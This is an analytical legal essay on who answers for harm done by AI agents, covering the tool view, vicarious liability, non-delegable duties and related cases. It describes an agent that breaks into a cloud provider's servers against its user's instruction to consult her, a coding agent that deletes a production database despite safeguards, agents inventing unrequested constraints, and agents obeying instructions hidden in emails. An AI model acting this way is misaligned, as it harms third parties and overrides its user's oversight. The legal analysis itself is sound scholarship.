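# Who Answers for an AI Agent: Vicarious Liability, Duties to Supervise and Negligent Entrustment Applied to the People Who Authorize It

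## Delegation, approval and the basics of fault

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions toward a goal someone has set. It may send an email, buy a ticket, delete a file or run code, often without a human checking each step. The law on liability for AI agents, which is still thin, determines who is responsible when an agent harms somebody. Only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognizes) can owe duties, be sued or pay damages. An AI agent is not a legal person, according to Solicitors Journal, so it cannot be liable itself. The loss either moves to a person or company connected with the agent or stays with the victim.

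Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when people hand work to other people. An employer pays for the carelessness of employees. A lawyer must supervise a paralegal's work, and a car owner who lends the car to a drunk friend may have to pay for the crash. It is an open question which of these rules fits a person who told an AI agent to go ahead. Solicitors Journal surveyed common-law decisions in 2026 and found no case that directly answered it, though in earlier disputes over ticket machines and trading software, courts focused on the people and businesses behind the machines.

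### The agent and the people around it

The most useful list of those people comes from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board under the digital ministry, published in May 2026. Hogan Lovells counts Singapore among the first jurisdictions to study the liability of AI agents in a structured way. The paper records discussions held between March and May by a working group of 27 named members, chaired by Alexander Woon of the Singapore University of Social Sciences, Cheryl Seah of the law firm Drew & Napier and Denise Wong of IMDA. Most of the other members came from law firms, universities and companies, and four worked for OpenAI, Meta or Google, which have an obvious interest in how much liability reaches developers. The views in the paper are not those of the members' institutions. It covers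 private law, mainly Singapore's, and leaves out criminal law, data protection law and insurance. It recommends no policy and has no legal force, but it is a good record of where informed lawyers agree and disagree.

The group found no consensus on what an AI agent is, so it looked for the features that matter to liability and identified three: autonomy, planning and action. Autonomy is how much happens between the instruction and the outcome without human intervention. Planning is the capacity to break a goal into steps and to try something else when a step fails. As for action, in a typical agent a large language model chooses the next step and a tool, usually ordinary code, carries it out. An agent can therefore send a mistaken refund letter and move the money itself, while a letter drafted by a chatbot does no damage until somebody sends it.

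In the older sense used in agency law, an agent is a legal person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can bind the principal to a contract. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. IMDA's group briefly considered whether agency rules could still attribute a system's acts to the company that authorized them, then gave priority to contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs).

The group sorted everyone else into seven categories:

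| Actor | What it does | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model that plans and selects tools | Training data, safety tests, built-in limits |
| Tooling provider | Supplies the tools, such as software that operates a web browser | How the tool works and who may use it |
| Platform provider | Offers a platform on which others build agents | Terms of use and the security of the platform |
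| System provider | Builds the agent and supplies it | Choice of tools, added instructions, approval features |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own business | Use case, data access, permissions, oversight |
| End user | Uses the agent for work or private purposes | Instructions, monitoring, approvals at set points |
| Third party | Suffers the effects | Very little |

One company may fill several of these roles. "Developer" covers both the company that trains the model and the company that builds the agent from it, unless the difference matters.

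The table has no separate row for the approver, the human who authorizes the agent to act, because people in different rows can give approval. A consumer who taps "allow" on a phone is an approver, and so is a manager who signs a form on behalf of a deployer. Approvers tend to be at the downstream end of the chain. Developers shape how the model behaves but cannot see most of its uses, whereas deployers and users know the use but can do little about the model's underlying behavior. An approver therefore decides whether the agent may act but has limited power over how it acts.

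### Three kinds of sign-off

A sign-off is an approver's recorded authorization for an agent to take an action or to act autonomously. The narrowest kind covers a single action, such as deleting forty files or paying an invoice. The agent shows what it proposes to do and waits for approval. If the approver reads and understands the request, the sign-off matches what they decided.

A standing permission covers a class of actions in advance. On 6 November 2026, three Singapore government agencies advised consumers to choose one-time approval over options such as "always allow", AsiaOne reported in *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026). Products for professionals offer both choices too. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can review every action or add rules that approve or block particular tools beforehand, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Somebody who grants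 a standing permission knows the type of action but not the occasion. Permission to delete files in a folder, for example, may seem harmless when it is granted, but the folder may later hold something important.

Authorizing deployment is broader still, because the approver decides that an agent may be used at all, with a given set of tools, data and permissions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is voluntary guidance for organizations, calls this giving the "green light". Under that guidance, an organization first limits what the agent can access, then judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable, since some risk always remains. That judgment binds only the organization. A company may accept a risk to its own systems, but its manager cannot consent on behalf of a customer who never heard of the agent.

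In practice, firms mix the three. IMDA's framework describes Dayos, a Singapore automation company that put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer; the employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases of software to live systems. Whoever approved this scheme made a larger decision than an engineer who approves one repair, and had to rely on predictions about future requests instead of the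 facts of a particular one.

This difference in knowledge matters because the legal rules that follow mostly depend on what a person knew, or should have known, when deciding. A broader sign-off lets the agent do more and leaves the approver knowing less about any particular thing it will do.

### Fault, and liability without it

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a café owner who mops the floor and puts out no warning sign may be liable if a customer slips and breaks a wrist. Negligence is the usual route to compensation between strangers, who have no contract to sue under. Its elements are much the same across common-law countries, and a claimant must prove all of them.

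The customer must first show that the owner owed a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take care for people in the customer's position. It is settled that a business owes this duty to its visitors. In new situations, Singapore courts decide whether a duty exists by asking whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough ("proximate", in legal terms), and whether any policy reason counts against a duty.

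The next element is breach, which occurs if the owner does less than a reasonable person in the same position would have done. The law requires reasonable care, not perfect safety, so an owner who had put out signs and cordoned off the wet patch might not be liable even though the customer still fell. The standard is also objective, so a person can be negligent in law while doing their best. English courts, for example, hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one.

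Causation requires that the breach led to the loss. If the customer fainted and would have fallen even on a dry floor, the missing sign did not cause the fall and the claim fails.

Remoteness then limits how far liability extends. American lawyers call much the same issue "proximate cause". A fall is the kind of harm that a wet floor threatens, so it does not matter that nobody could have predicted exactly how the wrist would twist. But if the cleaning fluid gave off a gas through a reaction unknown to science, and the gas ruined paintings in the gallery next door, the gallery's claim would probably fail. IMDA's group disagreed about how this test applies to an agent that does something bizarre, and that dispute needs separate treatment.

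On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on how English law treats unintended harm from AI, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. Like most of the Singapore group, the Taskforce thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases, with some adaptation.

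Negligence law is designed to leave the loss with the victim when harm occurs even though everybody took reasonable care. For certain activities and products, strict liability instead makes the defendant pay without proof of carelessness. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a landowner's reservoir burst into a neighbor's mine, and the landowner had to pay although he had not himself been careless. Similarly, under modern product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injury it causes. New EU rules extend this to software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove the defect or escape, the damage and the causal link between them. The Singapore group did not agree on whether strict liability should apply to AI agents.

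A person can be liable for someone else's wrong or for their own. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while working, the employer must pay even if it chose the driver well, trained him and maintained the van. This is vicarious liability, which American lawyers call *respondeat superior*, and it makes one person answer for another's wrong. If the employer knew that the driver could barely see, the cyclist has a second claim, for the employer's own negligence in letting him drive. The driver remains personally liable in both cases, though the cyclist will usually prefer to sue the party with money.

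Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, which is a problem when the delegate is software. The taskforce's statement, as summarized by Solicitors Journal, treats the doctrine as hard to apply directly to an AI system but accepts that an employer may be vicariously liable for an employee's use of one. If the agent cannot commit a wrong, a victim who wants to hold the employer vicariously liable has to find a human employee who committed one, and the employee who signed off is an obvious candidate.

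### What "responsible" can mean

Jasmin Lau, a Singapore minister, told Parliament on 4 November 2026 that "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", as AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported. Lau wanted someone to answer for every agent, but "answer" can mean at least three things.

Answering for harm can mean paying compensation, which is a matter of civil liability and often falls to an insurer in the end. It can mean facing discipline or punishment, such as dismissal, the loss of a professional license, a regulator's fine or a criminal conviction. It can also mean deserving blame, a moral judgment that depends on what the person knew, what they could have done and how much choice they had. In the delivery example, the employer's insurer may pay the cyclist and the employer may dismiss the driver, but anyone who learns that the employer's schedule had left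 the driver with four hours' sleep may mostly blame whoever drew it up.

Official guidance on AI agents often doesn't separate accountability from legal liability. According to AsiaOne, Singapore's consumer advice is that users remain responsible for what their agents do and "may be held liable" depending on the circumstances and the law. This sounds like a rule, but the word "may" leaves the legal result open. Under IMDA's framework, the organizations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them likewise remain accountable. That is a sensible principle for running a company, but it does not settle whether an overseer owes damages to a stranger. In banking, regulators expect boards and senior managers to remain accountable for AI, and Solicitors Journal warns that this accountability may inform civil liability but does not determine it.

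### Alice and Dana

Two cases will test the doctrines. The first is a hypothetical from IMDA's group about a consumer called Alice. Company Y supplies her with a personal assistant, an agent that operates a computer much as a human would. Y's terms of use allow everyday activities, such as booking restaurants, and forbid illegal ones. They also include a disclaimer that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and that the user remains responsible for what it does.

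Alice gives the agent a secure link to a document, stored by cloud provider Z, that contains her name, phone number and credit card details. The card has a payment limit. As a precaution, she instructs the agent with every new task to ask her permission before handling anything sensitive or taking any high-impact action, unless she has expressly told it otherwise. Her examples are purchases and access to sensitive data that she has not already authorized.

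Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but Z's service is then down for maintenance and the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has industry-standard security. The break-in causes Z further downtime and financial loss and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning before the break-in, the agent classed the step as high-impact and said it would have consulted Alice, but concluded that she was asleep and the class might soon be full. Such reasoning is useful evidence, though it does not always reflect why the model acted. Z and the other customers want compensation.

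Alice approved the task but not the break-in. She reserved a say over serious steps, but only through an instruction in words. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do without changing what the software allows. IMDA's framework advises organizations to build human approval into system controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. Whether an ordinary consumer should know this is a separate question.

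Dana is a fictional engineering manager at a software company. The company wants to use an outside developer's AI agent to help maintain its production systems, the live systems on which customers depend. Dana signs a one-page form approving the agent with production access. Some weeks later, during a routine job, the agent deletes a customer's data. Nobody approved the deletion itself. The customer loses $200,000 and wants to recover it from Dana, her employer or the developer. IMDA's paper cites a similar real incident, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards.

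Alice is a private user, a disclaimer counts against her, and the people who suffered are strangers to her. Dana acted for her employer in the course of her job, and the victim is the employer's customer. We don't know what information was on the page Dana saw, what tests the company had run, whether she had time to study them, or whether she could have refused to sign without damaging her career.

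## The view that an AI agent is a tool and its user answers for it

The simplest view is that an AI agent is software a person uses, like a spreadsheet or a power drill, so what the agent does is something its user does. On this view, nobody has delegated anything, because a delegate has to be a person, and the law needs no new category for what the agent does.

The view has practical advantages. The user chose to run the agent, benefits from its work and could have done the job another way, while a stranger harmed by the agent had no say in its use. If a business could escape responsibility by replacing a clerk with software, it would have a reason to automate the jobs most likely to hurt someone. Courts also don't have to decide whether a machine can think.

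The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) supports this view. It summarizes case law, and judges often follow it, though it does not bind them. Under a comment to section 1.04, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is "at present" an instrumentality of the person who uses it. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

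Those consequences are often mild, because the instrument rule attributes an act to the user without establishing that the user did anything wrong. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail has probably not been negligent, and an injured pedestrian may have to sue the manufacturer instead.

### Contracts made by software

The tool view works best in contract law, where a person's outward conduct usually matters more than their private thoughts. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. The court reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault that collects several such cases.

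Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, applies this view directly to contracts. It allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The contract-law newsletter profhoffman describes this as a rule of attribution that treats whatever the agent did as the deployer's own act.

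The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) offers states a similar rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). An automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing it. The other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. These rules protect people who deal with the user but give little protection to a bystander who never made a contract.

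Attribution is harder when a legal rule depends on what a party knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside price data. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which applies when one party makes a mistake and the other knows of it. Computers had made the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

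The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. B2C2's programmer had not known of the mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything other than a gross error.

The majority's test suits a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. The programmer decides in advance how it will respond, so it makes some sense to ask what the programmer knew. Nobody decides an AI agent's responses in this way. The developer trains a model on data, the system provider adds instructions, and the user sets a goal, but the agent may still choose differently when given the same task twice. IMDA's group recognized that an agent may make choices that no programmer or user contemplated, and that a company controlling the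 agent might then disclaim liability because it had not expected those choices.

The dissent's test avoids that result because it does not depend on what anyone actually thought. The group worried that the test would make contracts less certain, since the outcome would depend on what a court later thought commercially reasonable. For AI agents, that loss of certainty seems worth accepting, because the alternative is to search for a state of mind that may never have existed.

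### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known AI case on the tool view concerns a chatbot that gave information but took no action. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline did not allow retroactive applications and refused the discount.

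Air Canada told the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

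Moffatt had to show more than the chatbot's error, because he claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but had little evidence to go on. McCarthy Tétrault points out that the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and that it might have defended itself by explaining how the chatbot was trained and tested. With that evidence, an airline could accept the chatbot's words as its own and still argue that it had been careful.

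### California's bar on the autonomy defense

California has written part of the tool view into law. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm FKKS.

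A defendant may still raise any other affirmative defense, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or company was comparatively at fault. These exceptions were missing from the version that the state senate's judiciary committee considered in June 2025. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected then that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The final text addresses most of that objection.

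The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) says the committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded by arguing that an AI had acted autonomously. It also stresses that plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their claims. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, also call the statute narrow and say it does not impose strict liability. A defendant can still admit using the agent and deny having been careless.

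### Intent without a mind

Some legal rules require more than carelessness. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If an AI agent composed and published the statement, perhaps nobody had that state of mind. The company that runs the agent could then be harder to hold liable than if an employee had written the same words.

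Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to close this loophole with objective standards. They argue that the law examines a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for instance, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had understood their effect, because people might otherwise censor themselves. Software has no liberty to protect and cannot be intimidated. But under an objective standard humans would still be the ones who pay, and fear of liability may deter them from useful activities too.

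Ayres and Balkin offer two substitutes for the intention an AI program lacks. A court could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could require reasonable care of those who design, maintain and use the program. Using an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. Where the law demands more than reasonable care from a human, as it does from a fiduciary such as a trustee, the same standard should apply to someone who gives the work to an AI agent.

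Ayres and Balkin's main example is a person who asks a language model to list somebody's crimes and publishes the invented answer. Because models are known to make things up, the user should take reasonable steps to check the answer. If models become reliable enough, the same user may reasonably trust them. In places Ayres and Balkin hold users responsible whenever the technology's risks materialize, which sounds like strict liability, but they apply strict liability only where the law would apply it to a human. Under their proposal, most users would be liable only if they were negligent.

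Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further in attributing an agent's conduct to the people behind it. They point out that courts have always inferred intent from behavior, and that they impute employees' knowledge to corporations, which have no minds. A court can therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without recognizing the agent as a person. In their phrase, the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". Five factors would guide the court:

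- how far the agent acted on its own initiative;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal around obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behavior is to explain;
- how risky the setting was.

The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

Gervais and Nay tested the persistence factor by asking an agent to build a web server while they introduced faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods but never changed its goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits and other constraints that nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay conclude that a company that deploys these systems cannot easily dismiss such behavior as a freak accident. That conclusion is fair within limits, but working around a technical fault is very different from breaking into someone's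 computer. The experiments were also designed for controlled conditions, and an AI agent, Claude Code, ran them and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering.

Their account also departs from the Restatement's, under which a program cannot be an agent at all, let alone an employee. They argue that a principal who gives an agent a broad mandate, such as "negotiate the best available terms", bears the risk of how the agent uses its discretion, which a tool such as a drill does not have. They base tort liability on the rule that an employer answers for an employee's torts.

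### When the agent departs from its instructions

If a user tells an agent to copy a rival's confidential files and it does so, using an agent makes little difference to the case. IMDA's group said the law can "look through" the agent to the person who gave the instruction. But when an agent departs from its instructions, or carries them out in an unexpected way, it may be impossible to find any human intention behind the specific act.

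To illustrate the problem, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe in *Operational Agency* a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the law regards an AI system as a mere instrument, but doubt that this makes the user liable. The request was lawful and general, and the user neither knew of the copying nor could practically supervise it.

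A rule like AB 316 does not solve this problem, because it removes only one defense and the claimant must still prove the claim. In negligence, that means showing that the user was careless, for example by choosing an unsuitable agent, giving it too much access or ignoring a warning. A legislature could impose strict liability instead, but it would need a justification beyond the fact that the agent is a tool, because people are not strictly liable for everything that goes wrong with their tools.

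It can also be unclear whose tool the agent is. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a shopping agent that logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that the agent had the user's permission but not Amazon's, as FKKS reports. If the agent had simply been the customer's tool, its login would have been the customer's own. The decision concerned computer-access law and went on to an appeals court, but it suggests that an agent acting for a customer can still be the tool of the company that supplies it.

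### Alice and Dana as tool users

Alice's agent broke into Z's servers to book her a class. On the tool view she used the agent, so in California she could not argue in her defense that it acted on its own. Z and its customers would still have to prove that she was careless. IMDA's group suggested judging someone like her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and by that standard she did quite well, because the card had a payment limit and she told the agent to consult her before any high-impact step. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, it understood that instruction and overrode it, so a more careful prompt might have made no difference.

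Y's disclaimer does not help the claimants much either, because it is a term between Y and Alice, and strangers to a contract generally cannot enforce it. Alice should therefore win, leaving Z and its customers to pursue Y or the model developer. But if the agent had merely booked the wrong class, contract law would probably hold her to the booking.

In Dana's case the user is her employer, which put the agent to work on its own systems. If the employer promised in its contract with the customer to keep the data safe, the deletion breaks that promise whether a person or a program did it. The customer can then claim its $200,000 without proving that anyone was careless, subject to any limit on liability in the contract. Dana made no such promise, so to recover from her, the customer would have to show that she personally owed it a duty of care and breached it by signing the form. AB 316 may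 not apply to her either, since approving an agent for others to run may not count as using it.

The company's position would be stronger if the lost data had belonged to a stranger, because the stranger would have to prove negligence by the company or by someone who worked for it. The company would be vicariously liable if a human engineer carelessly deleted the data, but the UK taskforce does not extend that rule to an AI system's own acts.

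## The view that an AI agent is like an employee and the enterprise answers for it

An AI agent that replaces a company's clerk may do the same work for the same customers and make the same mistakes. The company had to pay for the clerk's careless mistakes even if it had chosen and trained the clerk well, and several legal scholars think it should pay for the agent's mistakes on the same terms. This goes further than the tool view because the company would be liable even if no human in it had been careless. It would also affect approvers, since a victim could recover damages from the company without accusing the person who signed.

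### What makes an employer liable

A claimant who relies on vicarious liability has to prove that the worker committed a tort, that the worker was an employee or something close to one, and that the tort was connected with the job.

Vicarious liability is strict for the employer, but it normally depends on someone's fault. If a warehouse worker drives a forklift into a visitor, the visitor must prove that the worker was negligent. If the worker had a sudden heart attack at the wheel, he was not negligent, and the employer has no tort to answer for.

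Whether a worker counts as an employee depends largely on control. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. A homeowner who hires a plumber chooses the result but not the method, so the plumber is an independent contractor and the homeowner is usually not liable for the plumber's carelessness. English courts also impose vicarious liability in relationships "akin to employment". In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a sack of rice on the catering manager. The Supreme Court held the ministry vicariously liable although the prisoner had no contract of employment. The lack of a contract or salary is therefore not the main obstacle to treating an AI agent like an employee.

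### The scope of employment

The classic case on whether an employee was acting within the job is *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a cart knocked down a pedestrian in London. Baron Parke told the jury that the cart's owner would be liable if his men had made a detour while on his business, even to call on a friend, but not if the driver was "going on a frolic of his own". American courts still distinguish a detour, a minor departure from the job, from a frolic. Under the Restatement, an act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

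An employer cannot escape liability simply by forbidding an employee's conduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and overturned a competitor's bus. The company was liable because he was doing its work, though in a way it had banned.

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) extended employer liability beyond acts meant to serve the employer. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when a sailor came back drunk from shore leave and turned the wheels that controlled the dock's valves. Water flooded the tanks on one side, the ship slid off its blocks and part of the dock sank. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable, even though the sailor could hardly have been trying to help the Coast Guard. He reasoned that a business cannot fairly disclaim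 accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". A ship's crew goes ashore, drinks and comes back through the dock, so some damage by a returning sailor was a risk of keeping a crew there, even if nobody could have predicted that he would turn the wheels. Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if the sailor had burned down the bar, because the ship's presence created no special risk there.

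English courts ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorized to do that they can fairly treat it as done in the course of employment. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. He had the data only because his job was to send it to the company's outside auditors. The Supreme Court held that this connection was not enough to make the employer liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta against the company and not doing its business.

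An AI agent has no personal errands or workplace grievances, so it is less likely than a human to leave its user's business altogether. It more typically fails by pursuing its assigned goal with a method nobody approved, as in *Limpus*. Gervais and Nay's experiments, in which an agent changed its methods but never its goal, suggest that this is also a characteristic risk in Friendly's sense. The case is harder when an agent follows instructions that an outsider hid in an email, because it is then serving the outsider. But an employee whom a fraudster tricks into making a payment is still doing the employer's work, and a court could reason the same way about a tricked agent.

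### Why the employer pays

Courts and scholars usually give three reasons for vicarious liability. An enterprise that profits from an activity should bear the losses that the activity regularly causes. The employer can also reduce those losses by changing how it selects and trains workers and organizes their work. Finally, an employer is more likely than an employee to have money or insurance.

These reasons are not equally good. In *Cox*, Lord Reed pointed out that wealth alone does not justify liability. In *Bushey*, Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent many accidents, since the dock's owner might have prevented this one by fitting locks to the valves. He relied mainly on the fairness of making an enterprise bear its characteristic risks.

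All three reasons apply to a company that uses AI agents. To see the problem of deterrence, suppose a human clerk has a 2% chance each year of carelessly causing a stranger $500,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, and vicarious liability puts all of it on the employer. Now suppose an AI agent takes over the job and is equally likely to make the same error. If no human was careless, the company may pay nothing, leaving strangers to bear the $10,000.

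Some victims would prove that a human chose or supervised the agent badly. The table uses an assumed success rate of one case in five.

| Who does the work | Chance of a $500,000 loss | Expected harm | Company pays if victims must prove human fault in AI cases | Company pays if it answers for AI as for an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Equally safe AI agent | 2% | $10,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
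| More dangerous AI agent | 3% | $15,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Safer AI agent | 1% | $5,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

If victims must prove human fault, switching to the more dangerous agent cuts the company's expected liability by $7,000 while adding $5,000 to the expected harm. If the company must answer for the agent as for an employee, the switch raises its expected liability by $5,000, so it makes sense only if the agent saves more than that in other ways. A company that chooses the safer agent still pays less than it did for the clerk.

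Negligence law corrects part of this distortion. If a $4,000 safeguard would halve a 2% risk and so prevent $5,000 of expected harm, a court could find the company negligent for not buying it. But courts rarely learn about every test that a company could have run, and they seldom find a company negligent merely for using a technology too much. Liability without fault would therefore have most of its effect on precautions that a court can't easily see.

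Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, asserts that some corporations have already noticed the gap and are automating functions to limit their liability. That is plausible, though limiting liability is probably not their main reason for automating. In the example, an equally safe agent saves the company $8,000 a year in liability, much less than a clerk's salary. These numbers apply to a victim who is a stranger with no contract to sue under.

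### The missing wrongdoer

The employee analogy fails in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce kept the position from its earlier draft that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, which rules out an AI agent. Legally, the agent's error resembles the forklift driver's heart attack because harm has occurred but no worker has committed a tort.

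The taskforce did add another route to liability in its final statement: non-delegable duties. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) identifies this as one of the most important changes from the draft. The holder of a non-delegable duty stays liable even after properly giving the task to someone else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists the statement's examples: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to its patients, and the duty of those whose operations on a highway endanger its users.

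The taskforce's main example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a defective AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. A patient is harmed as a result. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe.

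For a patient, a non-delegable duty is nearly as good as vicarious liability, but few victims can rely on one. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe these duties as rare and trace their modern definition to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). The Supreme Court held there that an education authority owed a non-delegable duty to a pupil who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson organized by an outside contractor. In a typical case, the claimant is vulnerable or dependent, is already in the defendant's care, and has no control over how the defendant performs its task. The defendant has also delegated part of the function it undertook to perform, and the contractor has performed that part negligently.

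This last condition is hard to apply when the task goes to an AI system, since the system cannot be negligent. In the taskforce's example, the developer's fault supplies the negligence. If the developer was careful as well, *Woodland* does not clearly give the patient a claim. Courts would have to decide whether the duty covers a bad result that no human could reasonably have prevented.

A trust that pays may ask the developer for a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But the developer has to contribute only if it would also be liable for the same damage, so a trust that wants more protection has to negotiate an indemnity (a promise to reimburse it) when it buys the tool.

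### Proposals to extend the rule

American law has the same gap. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) contrasts it with a case that existing law handled easily, in which competing poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace programmed their pricing software to match each other's prices. Employees had designed the software to collude, so their employers were responsible. But an algorithm may cause harm through an unexpected interaction between one company's software, a use chosen by another and hardware owned by a third. Even when the software is at fault, a large team may have written it, and no single programmer's work may be enough to explain the harm. If every human behaved properly, there is no employee misconduct for *respondeat superior* to attribute to the employer.

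Diamantis proposes treating some algorithms as employees for liability purposes. An algorithm counts as "employed" if a corporation has substantial control over it and gains substantially from using it. When such an algorithm causes harm, the corporation would be liable as though a human employee had done the same thing. *Who Pays for AI Injury?* (Diamantis, 2020), an earlier essay, gives the reasons for both conditions. Liability makes a company more careful only if the company can change what the algorithm does, and it would be unfair to hold a company liable if it never sought to gain from the algorithm. The essay rejects the alternative of making algorithms legal persons, partly because nobody knows how to punish an algorithm.

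It is not obvious that a deployer meets the first of these two conditions. A company that rents an agent can restrict its access and switch it off, but it cannot retrain the model. It could argue that the developer has the control that matters, and the developer could reply that it never chose the job. Both benefit from the agent's work. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis sets out criteria that any model of vicarious liability for algorithms should satisfy, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and support for programming values such as explainability. Most available models fail them, though Diamantis remains optimistic about finding a better one.

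Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would apply strict liability more broadly. Like supporters of the tool view, Lior starts from the idea that AI systems are instruments humans use for their own benefit, but then compares an AI system to a "judgment-proof" agent, one from whom a victim cannot collect damages. The human principal pays instead, because the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Lior thinks rival analogies, such as owners and their animals, lead to much the same arrangement, in which a human in control pays for something that cannot pay.

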